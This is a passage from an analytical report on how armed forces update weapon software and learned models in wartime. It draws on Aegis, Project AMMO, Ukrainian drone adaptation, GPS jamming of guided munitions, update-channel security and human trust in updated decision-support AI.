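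Accounts differ on how quickly Aegis fixes reach the fleet. A Navy captain responsible for the system's missile-defence side told Aviation Week (2024) that they had taken between two weeks and three months. The earlier figure of "a matter of days" comes from Lockheed Martin's *Three hard lessons about speed from the Red Sea* (2025), which also describes crews installing the software themselves for the first time in a combat theatre. Both may be right, since the company did not say which update it was timing. The captain's range is more useful for planning because it includes slow cases.

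Preparation made much of this possible. Aegis software used to run only on its own special hardware. With virtualisation, it runs on ordinary servers, and engineers can replace the software or the hardware separately. By December 2023 the Navy had sent an over-the-air update to the destroyer USS Winston S. Churchill, the first to operate with a virtualised Aegis, according to C4ISRNET (2023). NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains Navy ships, expected six more ships to follow in 2024, a small part of a fleet with more than 70 destroyers.

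Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the updates improved the ships' defences. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for fiscal 2024 found too little data to determine whether the main versions then in testing were effective in combat, and reported concerns about the stability of the display and radar software. DOT&E still had those concerns a year later. These findings don't contradict Marks, because a narrow change can help against drones even if the larger system has unresolved faults. But his judgment and the company's are the only public assessments of the update itself.

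Installing an update during a war does not prove that it works in combat. During the Red Sea operations, the Navy changed the software of a missile package on the USS Indianapolis, a small warship, so that missiles meant for surface targets could shoot down drones. The ship was ready within months but never fired the modified system at a target, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Introduces C-UAS Capabilities To LCS Ship During Red Sea Operations*.

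During the 2026 war with Iran, the Navy again sent counter-drone software to ships already at sea, Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson said in April (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*). He credited automated testing and virtualised systems but gave no delivery times. In Breaking Defense's *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software*, two Navy Department officials write that over-the-air updates, which began with email and other office systems, now reach radar, sonar and weapons. The pace is slower for the fleet as a whole. Lockheed Martin plans to update and certify its new combat-system software on a six-month cycle (Taylor, 2026, *Integrated Combat System baseline delivered to U.S. Navy by Lockheed Martin*).

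### Project AMMO and the mine-hunting drones

Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is a better test than Aegis of whether a force can deliver learned models quickly, because the Aegis updates changed conventional software. The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, started the project together in 2022. It supplies underwater drones with models that use sonar to distinguish mines from harmless objects such as fish traps. These models need frequent retraining because a mine looks different on sand than among rocks.

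Getting a new AI model onto the Navy's underwater drones used to take six months, partly because the Navy tied software changes to hardware maintenance. In 2024 an officer leading the project told Bloomberg that it now took less than a week. The Navy sends the model by radio when a drone surfaces, without lifting the drone out of the water.

The published figures for the gain do not measure quite the same thing:

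| Source | Claim | Implied change |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Unit | 97 percent less time to update models, in a 2023 exercise | About 33 times faster |
| Domino | Deployment cut from 6 months to 6 days | About 30 times faster |
| Domino | Retraining cut from 12 months to 6 days | About 60 times faster |
| Latent AI | Model updates 18 times faster | 18 times faster |

The unit's figure comes from Edwards, in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*. Cutting six months by 97 percent leaves five or six days, which matches the deployment time in *Mean time to effect* (2026) by Domino, the company that integrates the project's tools. An 18-fold gain would leave about ten days. Domino also refers to a single six-day cycle, but if retraining and deployment each take six days, the total is twelve.

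The evidence on how quickly models can be updated comes from exercises. In the autumn of 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained models on a wider range of threats and sent them back to operators during the same exercise. This was a stronger demonstration than sending a finished file because it included retraining the models. However, it did not include the weeks or months in which a drone might overlook a new mine before anyone noticed.

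The Iran war gave the project a wartime purpose. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) reports that Domino received a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand the project as the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino had received a $16.5 million award a year earlier, when the project was already expanding beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). Domino's chief operating officer said the software could let the Navy prepare drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. A Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment.

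Mine-hunting also suits fast updates. A mine stays in place and does not usually attack the drone, and sailors review the images before they declare an area clear. The drone also surfaces now and then where it is safe. A drone flying a single mission over a jammed front line has none of these advantages.

### Fleets on mixed versions

While an update spreads, units run different versions. If a new version comes out every week and each unit has an even chance of receiving it that week, then at the end of any week half the units will have the newest version, a quarter will be one version behind, an eighth will be two behind, and an eighth will be three or more behind. The units furthest behind will often be those with the worst communication links, and they may also be doing most of the fighting.

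Different hardware makes the split between software versions permanent. DOT&E has to plan tests of the F-35's newer software on jets with the old computers and on jets with the new ones. Aegis has at least five versions in one series, and the newest destroyers have a different design that the Navy expects to keep assessing until fiscal 2028. In the Red Sea, the Navy sent fixes to deployed ships before merging them into the standard versions. This gets help to the ships in danger but adds temporary versions to the existing ones.

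Allies that bought the same weapon may wait even longer, because they may need export permission for the update, have older processors or insist on their own tests. Suppose an update teaches drones to recognise an ally's new armoured vehicle as friendly. Drones with the old model may still mark the vehicle as a target, and the ally's troops cannot tell from the ground which version a drone is running. Commanders need a list of which units have which version, and they cannot rely on the correction until every unit has it.

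### One fault in every system

Delivering an update quickly to the whole fleet prevents mixed versions but creates the risk that one fault disables every ship's software at once. Suppose that each of 20 ships has a 5 percent chance of a serious software failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, one ship fails on average, and all 20 will practically never fail on the same day. If all 20 receive one update with a 5 percent chance of a fatal fault, the average is still one ship, but there is a 5 percent chance that the whole fleet loses its software at once.

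A faulty update crashed civilian computers around the world on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, had sent a small file of threat-detection data to Windows computers. The file made the company's program try to read a 21st input value when it had only 20, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed treatment.

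CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but this did not help computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again at every restart before they could download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. Ten days later the company reported that about 99 percent of its customers' systems were back online. Most affected customers had working offices and staff who could reach the machines, but a brigade in combat would have had neither the time nor the technicians to make these repairs.

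The company released new versions of its program in stages but sent this kind of data file to everyone at once. A bug in the automatic checker also let the file through. A data file can stop a system too, depending on what the program does with it. Armed forces could easily make the same distinction between code and data, because data files seem safer than new code and often reach the field faster.

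### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a few systems get the update first, and the rest receive it only if those work. Even one test machine would probably have exposed the CrowdStrike fault within minutes. Rarer faults need more use. Suppose five ships try an update for three days and each uses the affected function 20 times a day, for 300 uses in all:

| Share of uses in which the fault appears | Chance of seeing it at least once |
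|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% |

Like a combat unit's own tests, a staged release therefore catches common faults but can easily miss a targeting model's rare mistakes.

Holding an update back in battle, like slow testing, leaves units fighting with the old software. Commanders whose units have to wait will ask for the update early, and some will be right to do so. The units chosen for the trial may also not face the conditions that matter. The Lincoln's strike group tried the Aegis changes in training, but Marks called the Red Sea one of the most difficult places in the world for radar. A trial elsewhere could show that the software was stable without showing how it would perform in the Red Sea. The results also have to come back over the same poor links. If three of ten updated drones do not return, their unit may be unable to tell whether the update, jamming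 or enemy fire was responsible.

Running the new version beside the old one avoids part of this dilemma. In April 2021 Seiko Okano, then the Navy's program executive officer for integrated warfare systems, outlined such a plan for Aegis, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. Ships at sea would receive new code and run it in the background on a "virtual twin", a separate copy of the combat system, while the existing software stayed in use. The crew could compare the two on real radar data without letting untried code control a weapon. This requires spare computers on the ship, and the crew cannot learn from the comparison what would have happened if the new version had been in control.

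Rollback means returning a system to its previous version. The Navy's software for command and control at sea can already do this if a new installation causes trouble, according to Ship Universe's *Warships Are Getting Over-the-Air Updates*. The simplest way to roll back is to keep the old version in a second area of storage and restart from there. For a 5-gigabyte model, this takes another 5 gigabytes. A system without the space has to download the old version again, which takes another week on the slow link in the earlier example.

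Rollback has other limits in combat. It is impossible for a missile already in flight, and elsewhere it restores the error that the update was meant to correct, perhaps just when the enemy is exploiting it. If neighbouring units have already moved to a new message format, the old version may be unable to read their messages. A computer can switch back automatically when new software fails to start, but if a model starts normally and then misidentifies ambulances, someone has to notice the mistakes first.

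### The update channel as a target

Anyone who controls the channel that delivers updates can reach every system that receives them. Dertien made the same point about software-driven aircraft, saying they gave his own side flexibility but were "also great for our enemy". An attacker may want to insert false software, block a real correction, or intercept an update to learn which weakness it repairs.

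Digital signatures are the standard protection against false software. The developer runs the finished file through a calculation that uses a secret key and attaches the result. Before installing the file, the receiving system checks that result with a matching public key. If anyone has altered even one bit, the check fails. Encryption is a separate measure that keeps outsiders from reading the file.

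A valid signature shows that the file came from someone with the key and did not change on the way, but not that the update is good. CrowdStrike's faulty file was genuine, and a developer can correctly sign a model trained on data that an enemy has poisoned. Signing also fails if an attacker steals the key, so developers have to keep keys away from ordinary office computers and require more than one person to approve their use.

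The 2022 attack on Viasat shows why verifying software files is not enough. On 24 February, as Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and other European countries stopped working. Viasat, the American company that owned the network, reported that intruders had entered a part of it used to manage the modems and sent legitimate management commands to many of them at once, overwriting data they needed to connect. Viasat supplied nearly 30,000 replacement modems. A German manufacturer also lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

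The attackers used the operator's own means of control. A military system therefore has to check who may issue a command as well as where a file came from, and limit how many machines any one account can change in an hour. Like a staged release, this limit gives defenders time to react before the whole fleet is affected. The Booz Allen executives propose a related approach called zero trust, in which every device, program and user must prove its identity each time it requests data. They add that software on a captured vehicle should lose its access. A jammed vehicle may be unable to complete these checks, so its designers must decide beforehand whether it will keep running the old version or accept a partly verified update.

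Security measures can also prevent rollback. An attacker who cannot forge a signature may instead send an old, properly signed version with a known weakness, so systems refuse any version older than the one they have. The same rule stops a unit from undoing a bad update, unless the old version is already stored on board and the system is permitted to use it. Otherwise the developers have to re-sign the old software under a new version number and send it over whatever link the unit still has.

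## Updating against an adapting enemy

The enemy can see when a jammer or decoy stops working and replace it, so a correction that was right when developers started on it may be out of date by the time it reaches the front. Patriot's clock error, by contrast, stayed the same while engineers worked on it.

### When the fix arrives too late

Suppose the enemy introduces a new countermeasure every A days, and each one defeats the system completely until a fix arrives L days later. L is the correction time, counted from the countermeasure's first use. In each cycle the system fails for L days and works for the rest, so the share of time it works is

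1 − L/A, or zero if L is at least A

If each correction takes 10 days, the system works 67 percent of the time against an enemy that changes every 30 days and 29 percent against one that changes every 14. If the enemy changes every 10 days, each fix is useless on the day it arrives. Cutting the correction time to 5 days raises the 30-day figure to 83 percent and the 14-day figure to 64 percent. Faster correction therefore helps more against an enemy that changes quickly.

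Few enemies keep to a timetable. If the changes come at random with the same average gap, some gaps are long enough for even a slow fix to be useful, and the share becomes e^(−L/A). An enemy may also keep a countermeasure until a fix defeats it and only then spend A days on the next one, which makes the share A/(A + L). For a correction time of 10 days:

| A, in days | Regular changes | Random changes | Enemy reacts only to a working fix |
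|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 72% | 75% |
| 14 | 29% | 49% | 58% |
| 10 | 0% | 37% | 50% |

All three versions leave out several complications. Most countermeasures reduce a weapon's success rate without bringing it to zero, and they rarely appear along a whole front on the same day. Old countermeasures stay in use, so an old fix may still be useful. The formulas also assume that every unit gets the fix at once, the fix breaks nothing else, and soldiers are still using the weapon when the fix arrives.

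### How Ukraine changes its drones

The best evidence that fast updating works comes from Ukrainian drones. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. In 2023, first-person-view drones mostly used two radio frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer that spreads the same power over ten times as many frequencies puts a tenth of it on each, so the change forced armies to field many more jammers. Molloy found that jammers at the front still could not cover the whole range.

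Drone makers changed the video link too. Anyone with a portable receiver tuned to the right frequency could watch the old analogue picture and see where a drone was heading. Digital links that hop between frequencies made this much harder. One interviewee said that the software, circuit boards and frequencies had all changed within a single year.

Such changes are quick because units have direct contact with drone makers and because the drones are modular. Engineers attached to Ukrainian units work directly with private developers, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*. A company commander in a marine drone battalion told UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, that some manufacturers had adjusted their drones to his unit's needs. According to CSIS, adding a sensor, a relay or a bomb release turns the same basic drone into a different weapon. A workshop can swap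 a jammed radio in much the same way.

The high rate of loss also helps. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy. If units held 100,000 in stock, they would use them up in about 15 days, and the replacements could come from the factory with the new version installed, so nobody would have to update the drones already in storage. Trying a change on 1 percent of a month's drones would give 2,000 flights, far more than the 299 trials needed to rule out a 1 percent failure rate, provided someone recorded the results.

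Battlefield technology is changing rapidly, but exact cycle times are harder to establish. Molloy concludes that innovation takes weeks rather than months or years. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) gives the most detailed figures, though it cites no source for them: new battlefield technology lasted about seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three or four in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank, estimated more cautiously that cycles typically take a few months and sometimes a few weeks. The American programme manager who told UNITED24 Media that Ukrainian feedback loops were "incredibly fast" gave no figure.

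These are judgments by people close to the war, and none comes from a published log of when each countermeasure appeared and when the fix arrived. Some describe how long a technology lasts, which is closer to A in the model, while others describe how long engineers take to replace it, which is L. If The Strategist's figures are roughly right, a force whose correction time stayed at 30 days would have had a working system about 86 percent of the time in 2022 and 14 percent in early 2025 (taking A as 210 and 35 days).

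Short cycles also affect how a force should release an update. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimated that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge, according to Kyiv Post. The enemy can start developing them as soon as it encounters the new version. If five units try an update in combat for a week before the rest receive it, about half of that time will have passed. A force could instead hold the update back and give it to everyone before a major attack, but then any fault would affect every unit at once.

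Much of what Ukraine changed was hardware. Drone makers replaced ordinary cameras with thermal ones on many drones, according to CEPA. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable back to the pilot, are impossible to jam and harder to detect. A software update could not have turned a radio drone into a fibre-optic one. A source quoted by Wiggins (2026) said that Ukrainian engineers put electronics in the hollow core of the cable spool, while the Russians fill it with explosives.

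Learned models played a small part in Ukraine's record of quick fixes up to 2024. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* puts AI-guided drones at about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million that Ukraine contracted for that year, or roughly 0.5 percent. Kyiv planned to have AI guidance in about half of the drones it bought in 2025. Ukrainian models are small, so fast retraining is plausible, but the long record of quick fixes consists mainly of changes to radios, cameras and airframes.

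### Russian adaptation

Russia adapts too. Captured equipment and intercepted messages suggest that it innovates more slowly than Ukraine, according to GIS Reports, but once an idea is proven to work, Russia deploys it in volume. Its widespread use of fibre-optic drones is one case in which it has overtaken Ukraine, according to The Strategist.

Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told The Strategist that the real competition is now in producing more, not in inventing first. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose one side finds a fix for a new jammer in 2 weeks but can install it on only 10 percent of its drones, while the other side takes 6 weeks and installs its fix on 80 percent. Over a 12-week cycle, the faster side has the fix on an average of about 8 percent of its drones (10/12 × 10%) and the slower side on 40 percent (6/12 × 80%). The L/A model leaves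 this out because it treats a fix as something a force either has or lacks.

Ukraine's decentralised system also has drawbacks. Units and volunteers bought their own equipment, which was fast in the early years but by 2025 had produced a collection of incompatible systems. Official approval could still be slow. Lyuba Shipovich, whose charity supplies the army with technology, said that certifying a mobile drone-repair workshop took nine months, even though her own organisation had written the criteria.

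Russia has adapted its drones to counter Ukraine's cheap interceptors, which are built to ram or blow up Russian drones in flight. It began mass-producing a reconnaissance drone, the Supercam, with detectors that sense an approaching interceptor's radio and make the drone swerve. By 2026 it was also fitting some of its long-range Shahed drones with rear-mounted jammers. Such quick adaptations do not necessarily work. A senior Ukrainian official played down the jammers, and an American analyst called the early results mixed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*.

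Others have worked better. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) credits new Russian drones and tactics with hampering Ukrainian supply routes and helping Russian troops advance on key towns. Some of the later attacks depended on Starlink, the American satellite internet service. Its owner, SpaceX, blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, and the institute reported that this soon weakened Russia's ability to hit distant supply lines. Russian forces began looking for substitutes and were already using mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's signals. Russian programmers could not restore the service with a software update because SpaceX had blocked their access to it.

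### Guided munitions under jamming

Western guided munitions fared much worse. Many navigate by GPS, which calculates a position from faint satellite signals. A jammer blocks the signals with noise or transmits imitations. The weapon can fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates its position from its own measured movements, but small errors build up as it flies.

Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post in 2024, and a similar document described to The New York Times, contain the best public figures:

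| Weapon | Reported performance | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur, a guided artillery shell | Hits fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August | Ukraine reported the problem; the US stopped supplying the shell | Abandoned |
| JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one | Hits fell within weeks of its introduction in February 2023 | Improved guidance in May 2023 | Another low in July, but still in use in 2024 |
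| GLSDB, a rocket-launched glide bomb | Many missed after its introduction in early 2024 | Withdrawn and modified | Ready to return in March 2025 |
| Guided rockets fired by HIMARS launchers | Misses of 50 feet or more | Extra positioning equipment; attacks on jammers | Still in use in 2024 |
| GBU-39, a small glide bomb dropped by aircraft | Nearly 90% hit | No fix reported | Still effective in 2024 |

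Excalibur's hit rate fell sharply, but the exact figures are uncertain. Kyiv Post, summarising the newspaper reports, says the assessment covered nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. According to the assessment, its data had limits because crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and nobody observed many of the impacts. The reported cost of a successful strike rose about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million. At a constant price per shell, a fall in the hit rate from 55 to 6 percent should raise that cost about ninefold, so the two sets of figures probably use different counts.

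Jamming may not have been the only cause of the lost accuracy. Kyiv Post suggests that crews may have skipped some of the shell's laborious programming or worked from wrong target heights, and guided shells that do not use GPS also became less accurate. Kyiv Post also notes that a JDAM bomb should usually land within about 30 metres of its target even without GPS, if the aircraft gives it a good starting position, but some missed by about 1.2 kilometres. False signals or poor starting data from Ukraine's Soviet-designed jets could explain those misses, and each would need a different fix.

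Earlier trials gave little warning. In Excalibur's 2014 operational test, DOT&E estimated the shell's reliability at 97 percent, against a requirement of 90 percent. DOT&E also reported that American units had earlier fired 115 of the shells in Afghanistan with 87 percent reliability. These figures measure whether the shell functions properly, which it can do even while following a false signal.

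JDAM is the clearest case of an update that worked and then became less effective. The problem appeared within weeks of February, the improved version arrived in May, and by July stronger Russian countermeasures had pushed the hit rate to a new low. The correction took roughly two or three months and gave about two months of clear benefit. In the version of the model where the enemy reacts to a working fix, a system with those times works 40 to 50 percent of the time. However, jamming spoiled only some of the attacks, so JDAM still hit more than 60 percent of its targets for much of the year, and the update was well worth making.

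Fixing GLSDB took much longer. The bomb went into combat in early 2024 and Ukraine soon withdrew it, according to Euromaidan Press, so the repair took about a year. Part of the work was physical, with engineers reinforcing connections inside the weapon. Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025) reports that they then test-fired 19 of the bombs, but does not give the results. Even if all 19 had hit, the failure rate could still have been about 15 percent, and any result would have applied only to the jamming used in the test.

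By then soldiers had stopped using the weapon. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of purchasing, said that people fighting for their lives will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside". He was talking about a weapon that experts took to be GLSDB. Because soldiers give up on weapons that fail, a slow correction is worse than it appears in the L/A model. If a fix takes a year, developers have to persuade soldiers to try the weapon again, and in the meantime they don't get the combat data they need.

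The two governments disagree about who caused the delays. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that bureaucracy had slowed urgent changes, and one said Washington never answered their feedback on Excalibur. An American defence official replied that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes found solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. Fixes for JDAM and GLSDB took months, so if the official is right, the quick cases were probably changes in tactics or settings.

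Ukraine also found ways around jamming that didn't require correcting the weapons. It attacked jammers with drones before firing HIMARS rockets, asked for old unguided cluster rockets that have no signal to jam, and used British Storm Shadow missiles, which can also navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map. A force with several kinds of weapon can switch between them while it waits for a fix. Even so, Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that worked in 2024 to become much less effective within a year.

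### Electronic-warfare reprogramming

Air forces had a routine for keeping up with enemy changes long before weapons used learned models. A radar-warning receiver warns a pilot that an enemy radar is tracking the aircraft. It measures features of each signal, such as frequency, pulse length and the gap between pulses, and checks them against a library of known radars. Jamming equipment uses similar data to select its response. The library is out of date when the enemy changes a radar or uses a previously hidden mode.

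Reprogramming starts with a recording of the unknown signal. Intelligence analysts work out which radar produced it, and engineers write a new entry and check it against the rest of the library. The engineers then load the new file into real equipment in a laboratory and test it with simulated signals. Finally, they send the file to the squadrons, where ground crews install it between flights.

The check against the library is the hardest step to speed up. Suppose an enemy radar leaves gaps of 1,000 to 1,200 microseconds between pulses, and a friendly one at the same frequency leaves gaps of 1,150 to 1,300. A signal with a gap of 1,170 fits both entries. If engineers widen the enemy entry to catch a new mode, the receiver may start reporting friendly radars as threats, an error much like a negative flip in a learned model. Engineers can find the overlap by comparing the numbers in the two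 entries, but they can't do this with a learned model because it has no list of entries.

The F-35's version of the library is its mission data, the kind of file that personnel changed after the encounter with the SA-20 in 2022. The aircraft combines readings from many sensors into one picture for the pilot, so a wrong entry can affect more of what the pilot sees than a warning light. The US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which handles much of this work, eventually aims to produce a new file within hours of a new signal appearing. Early results fell well short of that goal. In an urgent reprogramming exercise in the mid-2010s, the F-35 laboratory needed about twice the working hours that the Air Force standard allowed for a mature system, DOT&E reported at the time. The office blamed missing hardware and clumsy software tools, among other things.

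The routine shows that a force can quickly correct the data on a costly aircraft if it keeps a laboratory and trained staff ready. Such corrections do not counter every enemy change. A new library entry can help an aircraft identify a jammer, but it cannot give a GPS-guided shell another way to navigate.

### From cheap drones to expensive weapons

Some of Ukraine's practices should carry over to any weapon. Engineers can visit units, and manufacturers can design radios and computers that technicians can swap, even when the weapon is expensive. HIMARS launchers, for example, received extra positioning equipment during the war.

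Militaries cannot run as many trials of expensive weapons as of cheap drones. At a hypothetical $500 per drone, 299 test flights that destroy the drone would cost about $150,000. The reported Excalibur figures imply roughly $100,000 per shell, so 299 shots would cost about $30 million. Units also use up expensive weapons slowly, so old versions stay in storage for years. If Ukraine's drone makers release a bad version, units lose some drones and reject the next batch, but a bad update to a fighter or a destroyer endangers its crew, which justifies slower testing and therefore a larger L.

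Corrections take even longer when a system's parts are tightly integrated. A drone maker can move to a new frequency by changing the drone and the pilot's controller. A fighter jet's radio may share antennas, computers and displays with other equipment, so engineers have to test all of them together when they change the radio.

Full autonomy removes the quickest way to correct a weapon's mistakes, which is for its operator to act differently. Ukraine's explosive sea drones sent pictures over a satellite link to operators on shore, who steered them to Russian ships. According to Kasapoğlu's *Ukraine's Drone War*, the operators could adapt to changing conditions, and the drones could enter combat sooner than anyone could have developed and certified a fully autonomous boat. A pilot who has seen one wooden decoy can avoid the next one the same afternoon, but a learned model that mistakes decoys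 for targets will keep attacking them until developers have collected enough pictures, retrained the model and delivered the update.

Yet jamming pushes forces towards autonomy, because a drone that finds its own target does not need a radio link. The enemy then tries to fool the drone's image model instead, using paint, nets and decoys that are cheap and quick to change. Developers face the same shortage of training images as with any new target. A fibre-optic cable lets a pilot keep control despite jamming, but only within the length of the cable.

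A more autonomous weapon may therefore have a shorter A and a longer L than the radio did. Small Ukrainian models might keep L to a few days for common vehicles in familiar terrain. No comparable wartime record exists for a large autonomous weapon, so claims that such weapons will adapt as fast as Ukrainian drones are predictions.

### Project Agincourt

The Pentagon is trying to build its own way to adapt during a war. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command and ordered Project Agincourt to create it by 1 October 2027. He said the lesson of Ukraine was that forces need a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Under an approach he called "warfighting acquisition", soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs would work together, and decisions about money would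 move closer to frontline units.

Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser. They run a Pentagon office for unmanned systems. An earlier Department of War memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, made that office responsible for coordinating all the department's unmanned and autonomous programmes. In October they told companies that combat units would serve as "incubators" and that the United States could gain an advantage by adapting at the front faster than its adversaries, according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. The Pentagon plans to use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop.

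A field result from one month can mislead when the enemy is adapting. On the Ukrainian figures, Excalibur would have passed such a test in January 2023, when 55 percent of shells hit, and failed it in August, when 6 percent did. If the Pentagon had ordered thousands of shells based on the January result, many would have arrived after the hit rate had fallen. A better test would let the opposing team change its jamming or decoys between rounds, and would measure both how well each weapon performs at the start and how long its maker takes to restore that performance. The published plans don't describe such a test, though they don't rule one out.

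West and Strasiser also want commanders in the Pacific and in Europe to choose different mixes of systems. This fits what Ukraine learned about local conditions, but it also means supporting more versions, with fewer trials of each. Ukraine's collection of incompatible systems illustrates this problem.

The testing plans lack detail. MeriTalk reported that the October letter to industry did not specify when operational testing would begin. The National Law Review expects West's office to handle developmental tests and a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. Giving the task force all three jobs should shorten L, because the people who see a failure could order the next trial themselves. But it raises the same conflict of interest as the command proposed in the Senate's defence bill, and there is little sign so far of an outside check.

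The project also doesn't control much money yet. Most funds for buying autonomous systems will stay with the services, according to The National Law Review, and the special purchasing powers that Hegseth wants for the new command may need legislation. The services have already started work, however. On 1 October the Army ordered faster work on a list of autonomous systems due by fiscal 2028. The list includes supply boats and reconnaissance systems, which units could try out repeatedly at modest risk. It also includes combat vehicles and autonomous fires (the Army's term for artillery, rockets and similar weapons). Ukraine's experience with cheap drones is a much weaker guide to these weapons and vehicles.

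## Updating decision-support systems and the people who use them

Decision-support software looks like the easiest kind of military AI to correct. It runs on servers, usually with good network links, so technicians can update it without opening missile containers or taking aircraft apart. They can install a new version overnight, keep the old one on the same servers and switch back within minutes. The software can also log every recommendation and what the user did with it, which gives developers far more data than they could recover from a wrecked drone.

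Correcting a decision-support system also means correcting the habits of the people who use it. An officer decides which recommendations to accept, and learns from experience when the software is usually right and when to check it. An update does not change those habits. If an officer no longer checks the software's labels for vehicles in open desert, and an update makes those labels worse, the officer will accept the new mistakes. Switching back to the old version may not undo all the harm, because by then some users will have adapted to the new one.

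### An experiment with a more accurate assistant

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will have to return to hospital. After a year of using it, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. If a tenth of all patients are elderly and all of the new version's mistakes are about them, it is wrong about one elderly patient in five, despite being more accurate overall.

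To measure the effect, the researchers paid online workers to sort objects into defective and sound ones with advice from an AI named Marvin. They assigned the right answers at random, so workers could not get better at the task itself, only at judging when to trust Marvin. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern, such as being wrong on every blue square. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. A worker who didn't trust the answer could have the computer work out the correct one, for no gain or loss.

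Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent for three groups of workers. In the first group, its mistakes kept the same pattern. In the second, they shrank to part of the old pattern, such as only small blue squares. In the third, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it used to get right. Workers in the third group did worse than workers whose Marvin never improved. Their results dropped after the update and recovered as they learned the new pattern. Updates that introduced no new errors improved results.

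The payments show why five extra points of accuracy could not make up for the disruption. Take a worker who has learned the old pattern perfectly, and an update whose mistakes all fall on objects that the worker trusts Marvin to get right:

| Marvin's version and the worker's habits | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, old habits | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
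| New version, old habits | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
| New version, new habits | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

Every 100 objects sorted with old habits cost the worker $3.00, and every 100 sorted with new habits earn an extra 20 cents, so the worker must sort 15 objects after relearning to make up for each one sorted with old habits. This is the worst case, and real updates will usually do less damage. But the payments reflect targeting, where one wrongly accepted recommendation can do much more harm than one correct recommendation does good.

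The workers were not experts, and sorting imaginary boxes is very different from choosing targets. But the experiment was easier than war in one respect, because workers learned after every object whether Marvin had been right and could notice the new pattern within minutes. A targeting officer may wait weeks for that information or never get it, as the strike on the school in Minab showed, and may keep the old habits for just as long.

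Bansal and colleagues also propose a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

It measures the same thing as the negative flips described earlier, but with a different denominator. In the example of the update that stopped recognising ambulances, the new model kept 870 of the old one's 900 right answers, a score of 96.7 percent. For ambulances alone it kept 6 of 36, or 17 percent.

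Ordinary retraining can score very badly. The researchers trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict outcomes such as whether a patient would die in hospital. The larger training set always gave a better model, but the scores were only 40 to 76 percent. Few military updates would multiply the training data by 25, so these scores are probably lower than a typical update's.

### Judging whether an update helped

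Users might protect themselves from a bad update by comparing it with the old version and rejecting it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well people do this. Their 280 participants watched a simple computer-controlled player collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its moves. The software then offered an updated player. Over five rounds, most participants saw the old and new players side by side and chose which to keep.

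When an update had made the player worse overall, participants' ability to pick the better version depended on which grid they saw. Those who saw both versions on the grid they had just corrected chose the better one only 42.0 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who saw a grid on which the two versions' scores differed most were right 72.7 percent of the time. The researchers had told everyone that updates could make the player worse. In another group, which received every update automatically, 65 percent of updates improved the average score.

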